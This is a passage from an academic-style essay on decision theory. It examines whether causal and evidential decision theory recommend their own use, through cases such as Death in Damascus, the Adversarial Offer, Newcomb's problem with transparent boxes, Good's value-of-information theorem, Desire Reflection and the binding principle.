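CDT can also conflict with itself because the agent's credences change while she makes up her mind. In the standard example, from Gibbard and Harper, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will go to whichever city is in his appointment book, which he wrote weeks ago using a reliable forecast of where the man would be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo.

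Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time. If p is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. CDT gives:

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Suppose he starts out inclined to stay, with p at 0.25. Aleppo scores 0.7 and Damascus 0.3, so CDT recommends a plan to ride to Aleppo. But once he has adopted the plan and p has risen to 0.95, Aleppo scores 0.14 and Damascus 0.86, so CDT recommends staying. The credence condition fails, as it did for Hugo and his twin, because the man's credences when he carries out a plan differ from those he used to rank his plans.

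Many philosophers dislike this instability. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that a permission isn't genuine if it lapses whenever someone uses it. Gibbard and Harper hold that "the strangeness lies in the cases". Any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is also a reason to think he would live longer in Damascus, so a rational person should be unable to settle on either city. Meacham finds this fairly persuasive for a single choice, since the man will still end up in one city or the other and won't do anything odd.

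Joyce gave a fuller reply in 2012, arguing that critics apply CDT too early, before the agent has used all the available evidence about what the acts would cause, including evidence from his own leanings. If the man leans towards Aleppo, he learns that Death is probably there, which makes him lean back towards Damascus. He should keep deliberating until his leanings give him no further reason to change his mind. Here that happens when p is 0.5 and both cities score 0.5. CDT then permits him to go to either city, even though he knows he will regret whichever he chooses.

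This seems to make CDT's two pieces of advice agree again. When p is 0.5, the plans to stay and to go also score 0.5 each, so CDT permits either one, both in advance and on the day. But this works only if his credences stay balanced until he can no longer change his mind.

### The traveller who keeps turning back

In a version by the philosopher Reed Richter, which Meacham retells, the man can change his mind at every step. He is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, and night falls in five hours. If he is still in the desert then, Death's jackals will eat him, which is a much worse way to die. He is also hungry, thirsty and tired.

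Suppose he follows CDT and sets off towards Aleppo. As he gets closer, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there. Eventually the better chance of surviving in Damascus outweighs the extra thirst, and he turns round. Then the same thing happens in the other direction. He wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

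The man can foresee that he will turn back, so one might doubt that walking towards Aleppo should make him more confident of arriving there. Meacham therefore adds that after each step the man may involuntarily take another step in a random direction. Being closer to Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there.

Suppose each hour in the desert lowers the traveler's utility by 0.1, and he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. The plan of walking straight to one city has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Wandering for four hours and then walking to a city has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So before he sets off, CDT rules out the wandering that it will recommend once he is on the road.

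Joyce's reply helps less here. To stay evenly divided when he has almost reached Aleppo, the man would have to expect to turn back, and turning back is what wastes his afternoon.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how someone could make money from this kind of instability. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

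Whichever box he buys, it has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3, so he can expect to lose 25 cents:

(0.25 × 3) − 1 = −0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing, but CDT recommends buying a box. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. His credence that the first box is full and his credence that the second is full must therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. CDT values that box at 50 cents or more:

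(0.5 × 3) − 1 = 0.50

As soon as the buyer has paid for a box, he will think that it is probably empty. Joyce's advice to keep deliberating doesn't prevent the loss, because if the buyer ends up evenly divided between the boxes, each still scores at least 0.50, while buying nothing scores 0.

In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He expects to follow CDT and buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he assesses that purchase as he would a stranger's. Its expected value is −25 cents, so CDT recommends paying the 20 cents to cancel. He loses that amount for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

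Whether CDT undermines itself here depends on how the buyer describes his strategies on Monday. "Buy the first box" and "buy the second box" each specify one act. The seller has already made her prediction, so CDT scores both strategies with the buyer's present credences, and at least one scores 0.50 or more. Under this description, CDT recommends a purchase on both days, although once the buyer has settled on a box, CDT will recommend the other one.

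But if he follows CDT on Tuesday, he will pick whichever box looks better then, and he doesn't yet know which one that will be. The seller's prediction tends to match his choice, so the expected utility of this strategy under CDT is −0.25, below the 0 for buying nothing. Jane, who didn't know her own credences, had the same trouble with Savage's theory.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to let him choose. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, and both follow CDT. She pays 20 cents to stop him. Pettigrew explained self-recommendation in terms of delegation, and here CDT recommends that one of its followers pay to stop another from choosing.

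A causal decision theorist can't explain this conflict in the way that worked for Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is made between the two decisions. In the version with the opt-out, the seller made her prediction before Monday, so the buyer can't affect what is in the boxes on either day. The only difference is that he predicts his purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday.

Even if the buyer is hard to predict, the seller can profit from any accuracy above 50 per cent by adjusting the prize. If she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, buying one of the boxes is still worth at least 5 cents under CDT, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the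 buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin to choose a box would protect the buyer from a seller who couldn't predict the toss. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, so it doesn't require him to toss one. And if the seller can see him toss the coin, she can empty both boxes when he does. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, and CDT would recommend choosing a box without tossing.

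### The price of a repair

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causal decision theorist could avoid the loss by using a range of credences instead of a single one. The first box is probably empty on some credences in the range, and the second is on others. If the buyer judges each option by the credences that are worst for it, he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this rule is Γ-Maximin, which can undermine itself even when acts have no bearing on the state, as in the example of the urn with red, black and yellow balls.

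Another repair is to look for a *stable* theory, whose advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. But Gallow proves that no stable theory satisfies a weak form of Savage's *Sure Thing Principle*, given some modest assumptions, such as that the agent can ignore an option that is clearly worse than all the others. The principle applies when two options lead to the same outcome unless some event happens, and the agent's choice doesn't influence whether it happens. It requires her to rank the two options as she would if she supposed that the event happens.

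The principle matters for self-recommendation. Suppose two strategies differ only in what they pick in one decision problem, and let the event be that an agent faces that problem. The principle then requires her to rank the strategies as she ranks their picks on the supposition that she faces it. A theory that violates the principle can rank the strategies differently from their picks. Gallow's proof doesn't show that every stable theory will do this in a case anyone is likely to face. But EDT is stable, and it undermines itself in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent.

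## Refusing free information

An agent who follows EDT can expect to do worse in Newcomb's problem if she looks inside the boxes before choosing, so she can have reason to avoid free information that bears directly on her choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that Savage's theory never gives anyone such a reason. His proof closely resembles the proof that Savage's theory recommends itself.

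### Good's theorem

Suppose the patient with two possible illnesses can take a free test before she chooses a medicine. The test is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever illness she has. Without it she takes Medicine 2, which scores 6.

Given her credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the illnesses, she has credence 0.44 that the test will point to Illness 1. If it does, her credence in Illness 1 will rise to about 0.73 and she will take Medicine 1, which will then score about 7.36. If it points to Illness 2, her credence in Illness 1 will fall to about 0.14 and she will take Medicine 2, which will score about 8.57. The expected utility of taking the test first is therefore:

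(0.44 × 7.36) + (0.56 × 8.57) = 8.04

So the test is worth about 2 units of utility to her, even though it is sometimes wrong.

For the general proof, write P(e) for the agent's credence that she will observe result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once she has updated on e. Her present score for an act is the average of these updated scores, so the two options compare as follows:

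Choose now: max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Look first: Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e)

On the first line she picks one act for all the results, while on the second she picks the best act for each, so every term in the second sum is at least as large. The totals are equal only if one act is best after every result she thinks possible. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the country or give each state the regime that most raises its residents' total income. Total income can't be lower under the second policy.

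In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The agent must be sure that she will conditionalize on the result and then maximise expected utility, and looking must not change the state. As an example of looking that does change the state, Skyrms cites a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which leaves it useless when it is needed.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to agents whose observations shift their probabilities without making anything certain.

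### From free evidence to unknown decision problems

Good compared looking at the evidence with not looking. In 1976 P. M. Brown compared rules for revising your credences once the evidence comes in. He showed that if you will choose by your revised credences, no rule has higher expected utility, by your present credences, than conditionalization.

In a single decision problem, though, many rules do equally well. The patient should take Medicine 1 whenever her credence in Illness 1 is above 7/16. So after a test result that points to Illness 1, any revised credence above 7/16 leads her to the same medicine as the correct 0.73.

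The ties disappear if Verity doesn't know which problem she will face. The statistician Mark Schervish (1989) and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein (2017) scored credences by averaging over many possible decisions. In Verity's tennis bet, if every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely, a delegate with credence c costs her £5 × (c − 1/3)² on average. Any departure from her own credence of 1/3 therefore costs her money, in proportion to the square of the error, a standard measure of inaccuracy. Pettigrew's test averages over problems in the same way.

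Learning which problem you face is free evidence, and a picking strategy is a plan for responding to it. Conversely, we can treat each test result as a decision problem. The patient then has four strategies, since she can pair either medicine with either result. Two of them ignore the result, and choosing without the test has the same value as the better of those two. By Good's theorem, following Savage's theory after the test is at least as good as the two strategies that ignore the result. The proof of self-recommendation shows that it is at least as good as all four, so Good's theorem follows from it.

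This gives a general link between the two tests. Suppose that looking and then ignoring what you see is worth as much as never looking. Then the best plan for using the information is at least as good as not looking. A theory that recommends itself will have you follow a plan that good, so it can't recommend refusing to look. If a theory does recommend refusing, then by its own standard it would lead you away from the best plan after you looked.

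Ahmed and Salow defend the part of this argument that doesn't depend on what you will do later. They call it *Conditionality*, the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question if she can do so freely. She might program a computer to bet one way if a coin is silver and the other way if it isn't, without ever learning which it is. Since she can also program it to place the same bet either way, the extra options can't make her worse off.

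Someone with the Allais preferences would choose differently in one of Allais's two pairs of gambles if she first learned whether the draw had fallen in the 89 per cent range. In that pair, she would rather choose without knowing.

Even an expected utility maximiser may refuse free information if her observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. If you glance at it, you learn the position to within one place. You can buy a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd, and another at the same price that pays $1 if it is even. Before you look, each bet is worth 50 cents to you, so you buy neither. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose 60 cents. If the position is even, you bet on odd and lose the same amount.

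You can foresee all this, so you should keep your eyes shut. The case assumes that you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance has given you, since otherwise you could work out that the hand was in the middle of the range. It resembles the case of Jane, who didn't know her own credences. The acts have no bearing on the state in either case.

### A look inside Newcomb's box

Act-state dependence causes a different kind of failure. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and she knows that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. If she looks, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

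Isaacs and Levinstein point out that she would most like to look for free and be sure of taking one box anyway. That plan scores as much as declining the peek and taking one box. She refuses the information only because she knows how she would use it under EDT, so the refusal and the self-undermining have the same source. Under EDT she would also pay not to hear the announcements about the Yankees and the Red Sox. In Weatherson's coin game, she would give up as much as 85 to avoid seeing the coin, which is the difference between the scores of always saying "Up" and of following EDT.

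In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz shows that EDT will accept free evidence if two conditions hold for every act and every possible result. First, the agent's credence in the result is the same given that she looks as it is given that she performs the act without looking. Second, given the act and the result, looking makes no difference to how likely any outcome is. The peek violates the first condition, because her credence that the box is empty is 0.01 given that she takes one box without looking, and 0.99 given that she looks.

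The tickle defence requires the agent to know her own leanings, and learning them is itself a way of gathering information. Skyrms also concludes that if this knowledge would lead her to take both boxes, EDT may recommend that she not find out what she is about to do.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't think the refusal to peek counts for much against EDT, because the agent is only protecting herself from a later choice she disagrees with. They offer a case where no later choice is at stake. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John. He will see two lights, each of which is red or green and indicates the result with 90 per cent accuracy. After any red light he may pay $1 to ensure that later lights are red too. The captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red.

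John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, his credence is lower, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself. EDT therefore tells him to pay if he cares enough about the difference, even though paying can't affect the coin.

But before he sees any light, a policy of paying is no evidence about the coin and can only cost him money, so EDT advises against it. The conflict over strategies therefore remains even though he isn't guarding against a later choice. The case is less decisive than the peek because it relies on disputed views about how to update when you don't know what time it is. Meacham's version of the test also sets aside agents who lose their memories, though Isaacs and Levinstein say twins who choose alike could replace John's two rounds.

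### When looking is a symptom

An agent who follows CDT has no reason to refuse the peek, since looking can't change what is in the box and she will take both boxes anyway. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, provided that the result doesn't change how much the agent values any outcome, or how likely an outcome is given an act and a dependency hypothesis. She may still learn from the result which dependency hypothesis is true.

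Schwarz disputes the proof with an example. Leo will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she forecast that he would look, and $2 in the white box if she forecast that he wouldn't. The other box is empty. Leo has credence 0.5 that she made each forecast.

If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is now worth $1.00 to him on average. If he looks, he will become confident that the predictor foresaw that he would look, and will take the black box. But looking has no influence on the boxes, so CDT evaluates this choice using his present credences, which make the black box worth only $0.50 on average. CDT therefore recommends not looking.

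The credence condition fails here, and the rain has nothing to do with it. Skyrms's proof assumes that the agent updates only on what he observes, but Leo also learns that he looked, which is evidence about the boxes. The same condition failed for Hugo, whose choice of a queue was evidence about his twin.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, had already identified the general problem. A *symptomatic act* is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. If this evidence might influence the agent's later choices, CDT may recommend against using CDT for those choices. If she knows she will use CDT anyway, it may recommend refusing free observations, or even taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

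A simple case (not Maher's own) shows how the last result is possible. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the million is in the opaque box, and that after she has chosen, but before she opens it, someone will offer her $20,000 for its contents. If she takes both boxes, she will think the opaque one is almost certainly empty and will sell. If she takes only the opaque box, she will be confident that it is full and will keep it. By her present credences, taking both boxes is worth $21,000 and taking only the opaque box is worth $500,000, so CDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

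If she could commit to keeping the contents, taking both boxes would be worth 501,000 and CDT would recommend it. This fits Maher's other result, that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control her future choices. By Leo's present credences, looking out of the window and still taking the white box is worth the same $1.00 as not looking, so CDT recommends against looking only because of what he will do afterwards.

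### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius turns the averaging step in Good's proof into a principle about preferences. *Desire Reflection* requires that how desirable you now find an act equal your expectation of how desirable you will find it later. He relies on a weaker version, on which updating on evidence should never by itself cause a violation.

His argument for it is that you should follow the advice of a friend who started with your beliefs and shares your values but has learned more. Your future self, after conditionalizing on new evidence, is such a friend. If you already know what she will advise, you should take the advice now.

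EDT violates the principle, as Mary's foreseeable change of mind in Newcomb's problem shows. Savage's theory satisfies it. CDT also satisfies it if the dependency hypotheses are detailed enough to determine the chances of each outcome given each act and the evidence concerns only what happens before the act.

Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, replies that sensible people can violate the principle. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance. She should obviously buy it. Later she learns whether she has won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 better off. She can foresee this without being irrational.

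A causal decision theorist can answer that winning is an effect of buying the ticket, so the principle shouldn't cover evidence about it. That is fair, but the restriction isn't neutral. An evidentialist can instead restrict the principle to evidence that is probabilistically independent of the act. EDT then satisfies it, because P(e | a) equals P(e) and the averaging works. This restriction excludes evidence about the contents of Newcomb's box as well as the lottery result. The principle therefore can't settle the dispute, since each side can restrict it to the kind of independence its own theory uses.

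In a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz accepts that the principle fails if "desirable" means "good news", but still finds it plausible as a claim about which act is more worth choosing. Ahmed's counterexample is a soldier who should buy armour before a battle. If a time-traveller tells him whether he will die or survive, the armour seems a waste of money either way. Schwarz replies that a soldier who hears that he will die and decides against armour should expect to die from a blow that armour would have stopped, and should then regret the decision. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem.

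CDT's success with Desire Reflection is also less reassuring than it looks. In an example that Arntzenius takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is; not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so CDT assigns 8.9 to pressing. But only psychopaths are at all likely to press the button. Johnny regrets either decision, because his credence rises to 0.9 once he decides to press, which lowers the value of pressing to −89, and falls to 0 if he decides not to, which raises it to 10.

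Yet Desire Reflection holds. Leo's credences imply that he has a 1 in 90 chance of pressing, so the weighted average of −89 and 10 is exactly 8.9. The principle guarantees only that his later evaluations will average out to his present one. It doesn't stop him from disagreeing with each choice as he makes it, and CDT can satisfy it even when CDT implies that he shouldn't look out of the window.

### Where the two tests come apart

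A theory can accept every offer of free information and still undermine itself. Suppose that the peek into Newcomb's box also reveals the combination of a safe that holds $2,000,000, and that the agent has no real chance of guessing it. EDT recommends looking, which scores 2,011,000, compared with about 990,000 for not looking. Looking and then taking one box would score 2,990,000, but once she has looked, EDT recommends taking both. Good asks only whether the information leaves her better off than ignorance, while the test of self-recommendation compares her way of using it with every other way.

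Conversely, a theory can recommend against free information even when its later advice would match its earlier plan, if looking is itself bad news. EDT, like CDT, tells Leo not to look, but for a different reason. If he doesn't look, the white box almost certainly holds $2, and if he does, the best he can hope for is the $1 in the black box. Once he has looked, EDT recommends the black box, which is also the plan it would have recommended in advance.

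CDT can also recommend refusing free information. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that one. A friend slips you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90 per cent confident that it is correct. If you leave the note unread, you can expect to get $1, because the dollar is in the box you will take. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect 90 cents. CDT therefore recommends not reading it. But if your credence is evenly divided between the boxes, every plan that names a particular box has an expected payoff of 50 cents, so following the note is the best picking strategy and CDT recommends itself. Taking whichever box you would have taken without the note would be better, but you can't write that down as an instruction because you don't yet know which box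 it is.

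## Does failing the test count against a theory?

EDT and CDT both undermine themselves in some cases, which may or may not be a reason to reject them. Pettigrew and colleagues say that no self-undermining theory can be correct, though they later suggest an exception that would excuse many of these failures. They give two arguments for the general claim.

### Can a correct theory forbid its own use?

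The first argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that are impermissible.
2. The theory is self-undermining, so it forbids every picking strategy in line with its own advice.
3. It is therefore impermissible to choose in line with the theory.
4. But it can't be impermissible to choose in line with the correct theory.
5. So the theory isn't correct.

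A defender might object to step 2 that the theory was meant only for ordinary choices, not for choices between ways of choosing. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that its proponents present it as universal, and that for every choice between strategies there is an ordinary choice with the same structure. The reply also works against this defence of EDT and CDT. Leaving instructions for a stockbroker is an ordinary act, and it would be odd if a general theory of choice didn't apply to it.

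The argument depends mostly on step 4. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew considers the objection that a correct theory could be wrong to use if it were too complicated for anyone to work out. The later article adds that using the theory might take a lot of resources, or that attempts to use it might go wrong. These objections don't help a self-undermining theory, because the test ignores such difficulties.

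Defenders of EDT and CDT have a better objection, which is that "choosing in line with the theory" is ambiguous. It can mean performing the acts that the theory permits, or adopting the strategy of performing them. If it means performing the acts, step 4 is true but step 3 doesn't follow, because the theory permits each of those acts when the time comes. If it means adopting the strategy, step 3 follows but step 4 is sometimes false. For example, suppose Ben's friends ask for more loans if he is known to lend. He should lend when a friend asks, but he should also become known as someone who refuses. Hardly anyone would conclude that a theory must be wrong because it implies both.

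Defenders of risk-weighted theory can't use this objection. When an agent has the Allais preferences, her strategies matter only because of the acts they pick, so it's hard to see how adopting a strategy could be wrong if every act in it is right. Newcomb's problem is different when the forecast is still to come. On Monday CDT ranks the one-boxing strategy 979,000 higher, because its effect on the predictor adds 980,000 and leaving the second box behind loses 1,000. The figures are the same for EDT when the boxes are transparent, except that the 980,000 comes from the evidence the agent's strategy gives about what she will see.

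### Conflicting advice

The second argument is about the conflict you face when you follow such a theory. The theory recommends one act, but it also implies that if you could have chosen how to decide, you should have ensured that you would do something else. Pettigrew and colleagues call this a rational dilemma, since the theory requires you to adopt a strategy that picks an act it forbids.

People accept such conflicts in cases of temptation. Ulysses should have his sailors tie him to the mast because the Sirens will change what he wants, distort his beliefs, or stop him from acting sensibly on either. Nothing like that happens to the agent with Allais preferences.

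Nothing like that happens in Newcomb's problem either, but there a causal decision theorist can point out that the agent has lost influence over the forecast. Similarly, an adviser can recommend running to catch the post before the last collection and advise against it afterwards without contradicting himself. But this explanation doesn't cover the buyer who pays to avoid being sold a box.

To excuse the change in EDT's advice, an evidentialist has to point out that the agent's strategy was evidence about which boxes she would see, and that once she has seen them, her act can't provide that evidence any more. Learning what is in the boxes isn't enough of an excuse by itself, because a picking strategy already allows for whatever she may learn, and Savage's theory never gives conflicting advice however much the agent learns.

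Pettigrew and colleagues mention that changing how the agent updates could also remove the conflict. A defender of risk-weighted theory could reject conditionalization and let the agent adopt whatever credences would make her later choice match her earlier plan. They consider this a significant drawback. The equivalent for EDT would be an agent who sees that a box is empty but still chooses as if it might be full.

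### Does it matter if the failures are rare?

The Allais example needs an agent who has credence 0.11 that she will face one particular choice and who will otherwise receive one particular sum. A real agent might reply that her life isn't like that. People similarly ask why anyone should worry about *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look fair to someone but together guarantee a loss, if no bookmaker will ever offer them.

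The usual answer is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that exists without them. Pettigrew has argued elsewhere that this isn't enough to show irrationality, so the 2025 article looks for failures across a wide range of credences about which problem the agent will face.

This appeal to rarity doesn't work for EDT and CDT. An agent could follow CDT everywhere, or everywhere except in Newcomb's problem when the forecast is still to come. If her credence that she will face that problem is ε, the second strategy scores $979,000 × ε more. With a credence of one in a million, the difference is only about 98 cents, but CDT still rules out its own strategy, as it does for any credence above zero. The same calculation applies to EDT and the transparent boxes.

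### The exception in the 2025 article

Pettigrew and colleagues say that a theory can "perhaps" be excused for failing the test when choosing a strategy causally affects, or gives evidence about, which problems you will face or the value of your options.

Some exception of this kind seems unavoidable, because without one the test would eliminate every theory on which incentives matter. For any theory that favors more money over less, we can imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone disposed to violate it. The theory will then recommend acquiring that disposition. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that no theory is safe from such set-ups.

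The exception also fits the problem with step 4. If a strategy has effects apart from the acts it picks, its score no longer measures only how good those acts are.

The word "evidential" is harder to justify. Pettigrew and colleagues explain the one-boxing pill causally: taking it leads you to face a better problem. They don't argue separately for excusing a theory when the strategy is merely a sign of something good. A causal decision theorist could say that EDT is to blame in those cases, because it treated the good news as a reason to adopt the strategy. An evidentialist will reply that this objection assumes CDT.

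The word matters for CDT too. The man in Damascus can't influence Death's appointment book by making a plan, but his plan is evidence about what is in the book. So CDT escapes blame there only because of a kind of impact that CDT itself tells him to ignore. One could make the exception stricter, so that a theory can appeal only to the kind of impact it counts when it scores options. The results are then:

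| Failure | Excused by the exception as written? | Excused by the stricter version? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with transparent boxes | Yes | Yes |
| EDT in Weatherson's coin game | Yes | Yes |
| EDT when Iris instructs her host a week ahead | No | No |
| CDT with the forecast still to come | Yes | Yes |
| CDT and the traveller who keeps turning back | Yes | No |
| CDT and the seller of boxes | Yes | No |

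Iris's case is surprising because the exception covers strategies that give the agent more evidence than the acts they select, but her instruction to the host gives her less evidence about the lesion than smoking would.

CDT has a similar problem if we adapt the case of Johnny and the button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose that Johnny can order an assistant today to press the button tomorrow, and that psychopaths are no more likely than anyone else to give the order. Under CDT, giving the order scores 8.9 and doing nothing scores 0. But if Johnny has to press the button himself and follows Joyce's advice to keep deliberating, his credence that he is a psychopath will settle at 1/11, where pressing and not pressing both score 0. CDT then permits him not to press, although it ruled out that strategy in advance. Iris's case is the strong kind of self-undermining, but this is only the weak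 kind, because CDT still permits pressing.

### Predictors who reward irrationality

Causal decision theorists were answering a related complaint long before anyone discussed picking strategies: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers like himself think they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is there. Gibbard and Harper express the same view in their remark about predictors who reward irrationality.

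Meacham finds the reply unsatisfying. It shows that CDT is consistent, which nobody doubted, but it won't persuade evidentialists, who think an act can't be irrational if the people who perform it predictably get the reward beforehand.

*Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar complaint using "alphabetical decision theory", which tells you to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make the theory's followers rich. We would rightly say that the predictor was rewarding a bad rule, but only because we already know that the rule does badly almost everywhere else. The charge that a predictor rewards irrationality can explain why a bad rule sometimes does well, but it can't show that the rule is bad.

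That seems right to me, but one-boxers are in the same position. Their greater wealth supports one-boxing only if we should judge an act by how well people who perform it tend to do, which two-boxers deny.

The complaint about wealth is close to the charge of self-undermining, but a theory can be open to the first and not the second. In a footnote, Meacham says the complaint has force when an agent can expect in advance that people who make one choice will end up richer than people who make another, and she will still make the second choice. But the test calculates expectations with the theory's own formula. So when the forecast comes before the agent's birth, CDT can recommend itself even though following it leaves her poor.

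### If the agent could bind herself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's expulsion from Eden on her inability to bind herself. Meacham generalizes this as the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Being able to bind oneself here means having an extra act available for each picking strategy, not having more willpower.

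Meacham finds that both theories pass the test if we accept the principle. An evidential agent binds herself to taking one box before she sees what the boxes contain. Eve binds herself to some finite number of pieces of apple, and the traveller binds himself to walking to one city. This is unsurprising, because when every strategy is available as an act, choosing the act with the highest score means choosing the strategy with the highest score.

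The principle helps EDT more than CDT, however. Binding makes the evidential agent as rich as anyone in the transparent boxes case and the baseball bets, so causal decision theorists can no longer use those cases to show that EDT's followers end up poor too. But binding doesn't help a causal agent if the forecast was made before she was born. It also wouldn't help the man buying boxes if the seller predicts commitments as well as she predicts purchases. On Monday he would commit himself to whichever box CDT valued at 50 cents or more. CDT would then no longer conflict with itself, but he would still lose 25 cents on average, just as he would if he bought the box on Tuesday.

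Meacham rejects the principle. His main argument is a comparison with *mixed acts*, in which the agent lets a random device choose for her. Some people defend CDT by pointing out that the man in Damascus would have a stable option if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. But the coin would change his situation by raising his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50 per cent, so this defence doesn't show whether CDT gives good advice to a man without a coin. The ability to bind herself would likewise change Eve's situation, so the fact that she would do well with it doesn't show that the theory serves her well without it. Omniscience would help her too, but we don't excuse a theory for every bad result that omniscience would prevent.

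Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a result doesn't count against a particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help EDT or CDT, because some rules avoid these results for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham constructs rules that do so by recommending the act the agent would have bound herself to. He concludes that a theory's failure to recommend itself counts against it, but is one consideration among many, so EDT or CDT might still be the best theory overall.

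I think he is right about Eve, who ends up outside Eden. But the defender of binding has a reply to the argument from conflicting advice. If an agent can choose a strategy and make it stick, she will never have to make the later choice. If she can't, she can't take advice about which strategy to choose. Either way, she never has to obey both pieces of advice. The theory still ranks its own way of choosing below another, however, and that would be a reason to trust it less even if no one could act on the ranking.

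### Standards and procedures

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, people should make themselves believe some other theory. He argued that a theory can be self-effacing without being false. In one of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not.

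Utilitarians often argue in the same way. They say that maximising happiness is the standard for right acts, but that most of us should follow simpler rules, because people who tried to calculate the happiest outcome every time would do it badly and alarm their friends. A causal decision theorist can likewise say that CDT is the standard for rational acts and also determines which procedure an agent should adopt, which may be one that takes one box. Meacham also treats decision theory as an account of how one ought to act, not how one ought to reason.

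If this defence worked everywhere, supporters of risk-weighted theory could use it too, and the test would have no force against the theories it was designed for. But a picking strategy is only a list of acts, one for each problem, and not a procedure in the utilitarian's sense. The test ignores the reasoning that leads to those acts. Parfit's drug helps because the robber can see that the man has taken it. If nobody responds to the strategy and it isn't a sign of anything, nothing comparable explains why a list of rational acts would be irrational to adopt. So Parfit's defence covers much the same cases as the causal half of the exception in the 2025 article.

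The distinction came up in 2019 in the comments on Shlegeris's *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter who posts as bmg pointed out that "agents shouldn't use CDT as their procedure" doesn't imply "CDT is the wrong standard" without a further premise, *No Self-Effacement*. This premise says that a standard is false if agents shouldn't adopt the procedure that goes with it. But bmg was more convinced by a rival principle, *Don't Make Things Worse*, which says that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely leave things worse.

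The transparent boxes show why we can't accept both No Self-Effacement and Don't Make Things Worse. Before the forecast, it is rational to commit yourself to taking one box whatever you see. If No Self-Effacement is true, it is then rational to leave behind $1,000 that you can see, but Don't Make Things Worse implies that it isn't.

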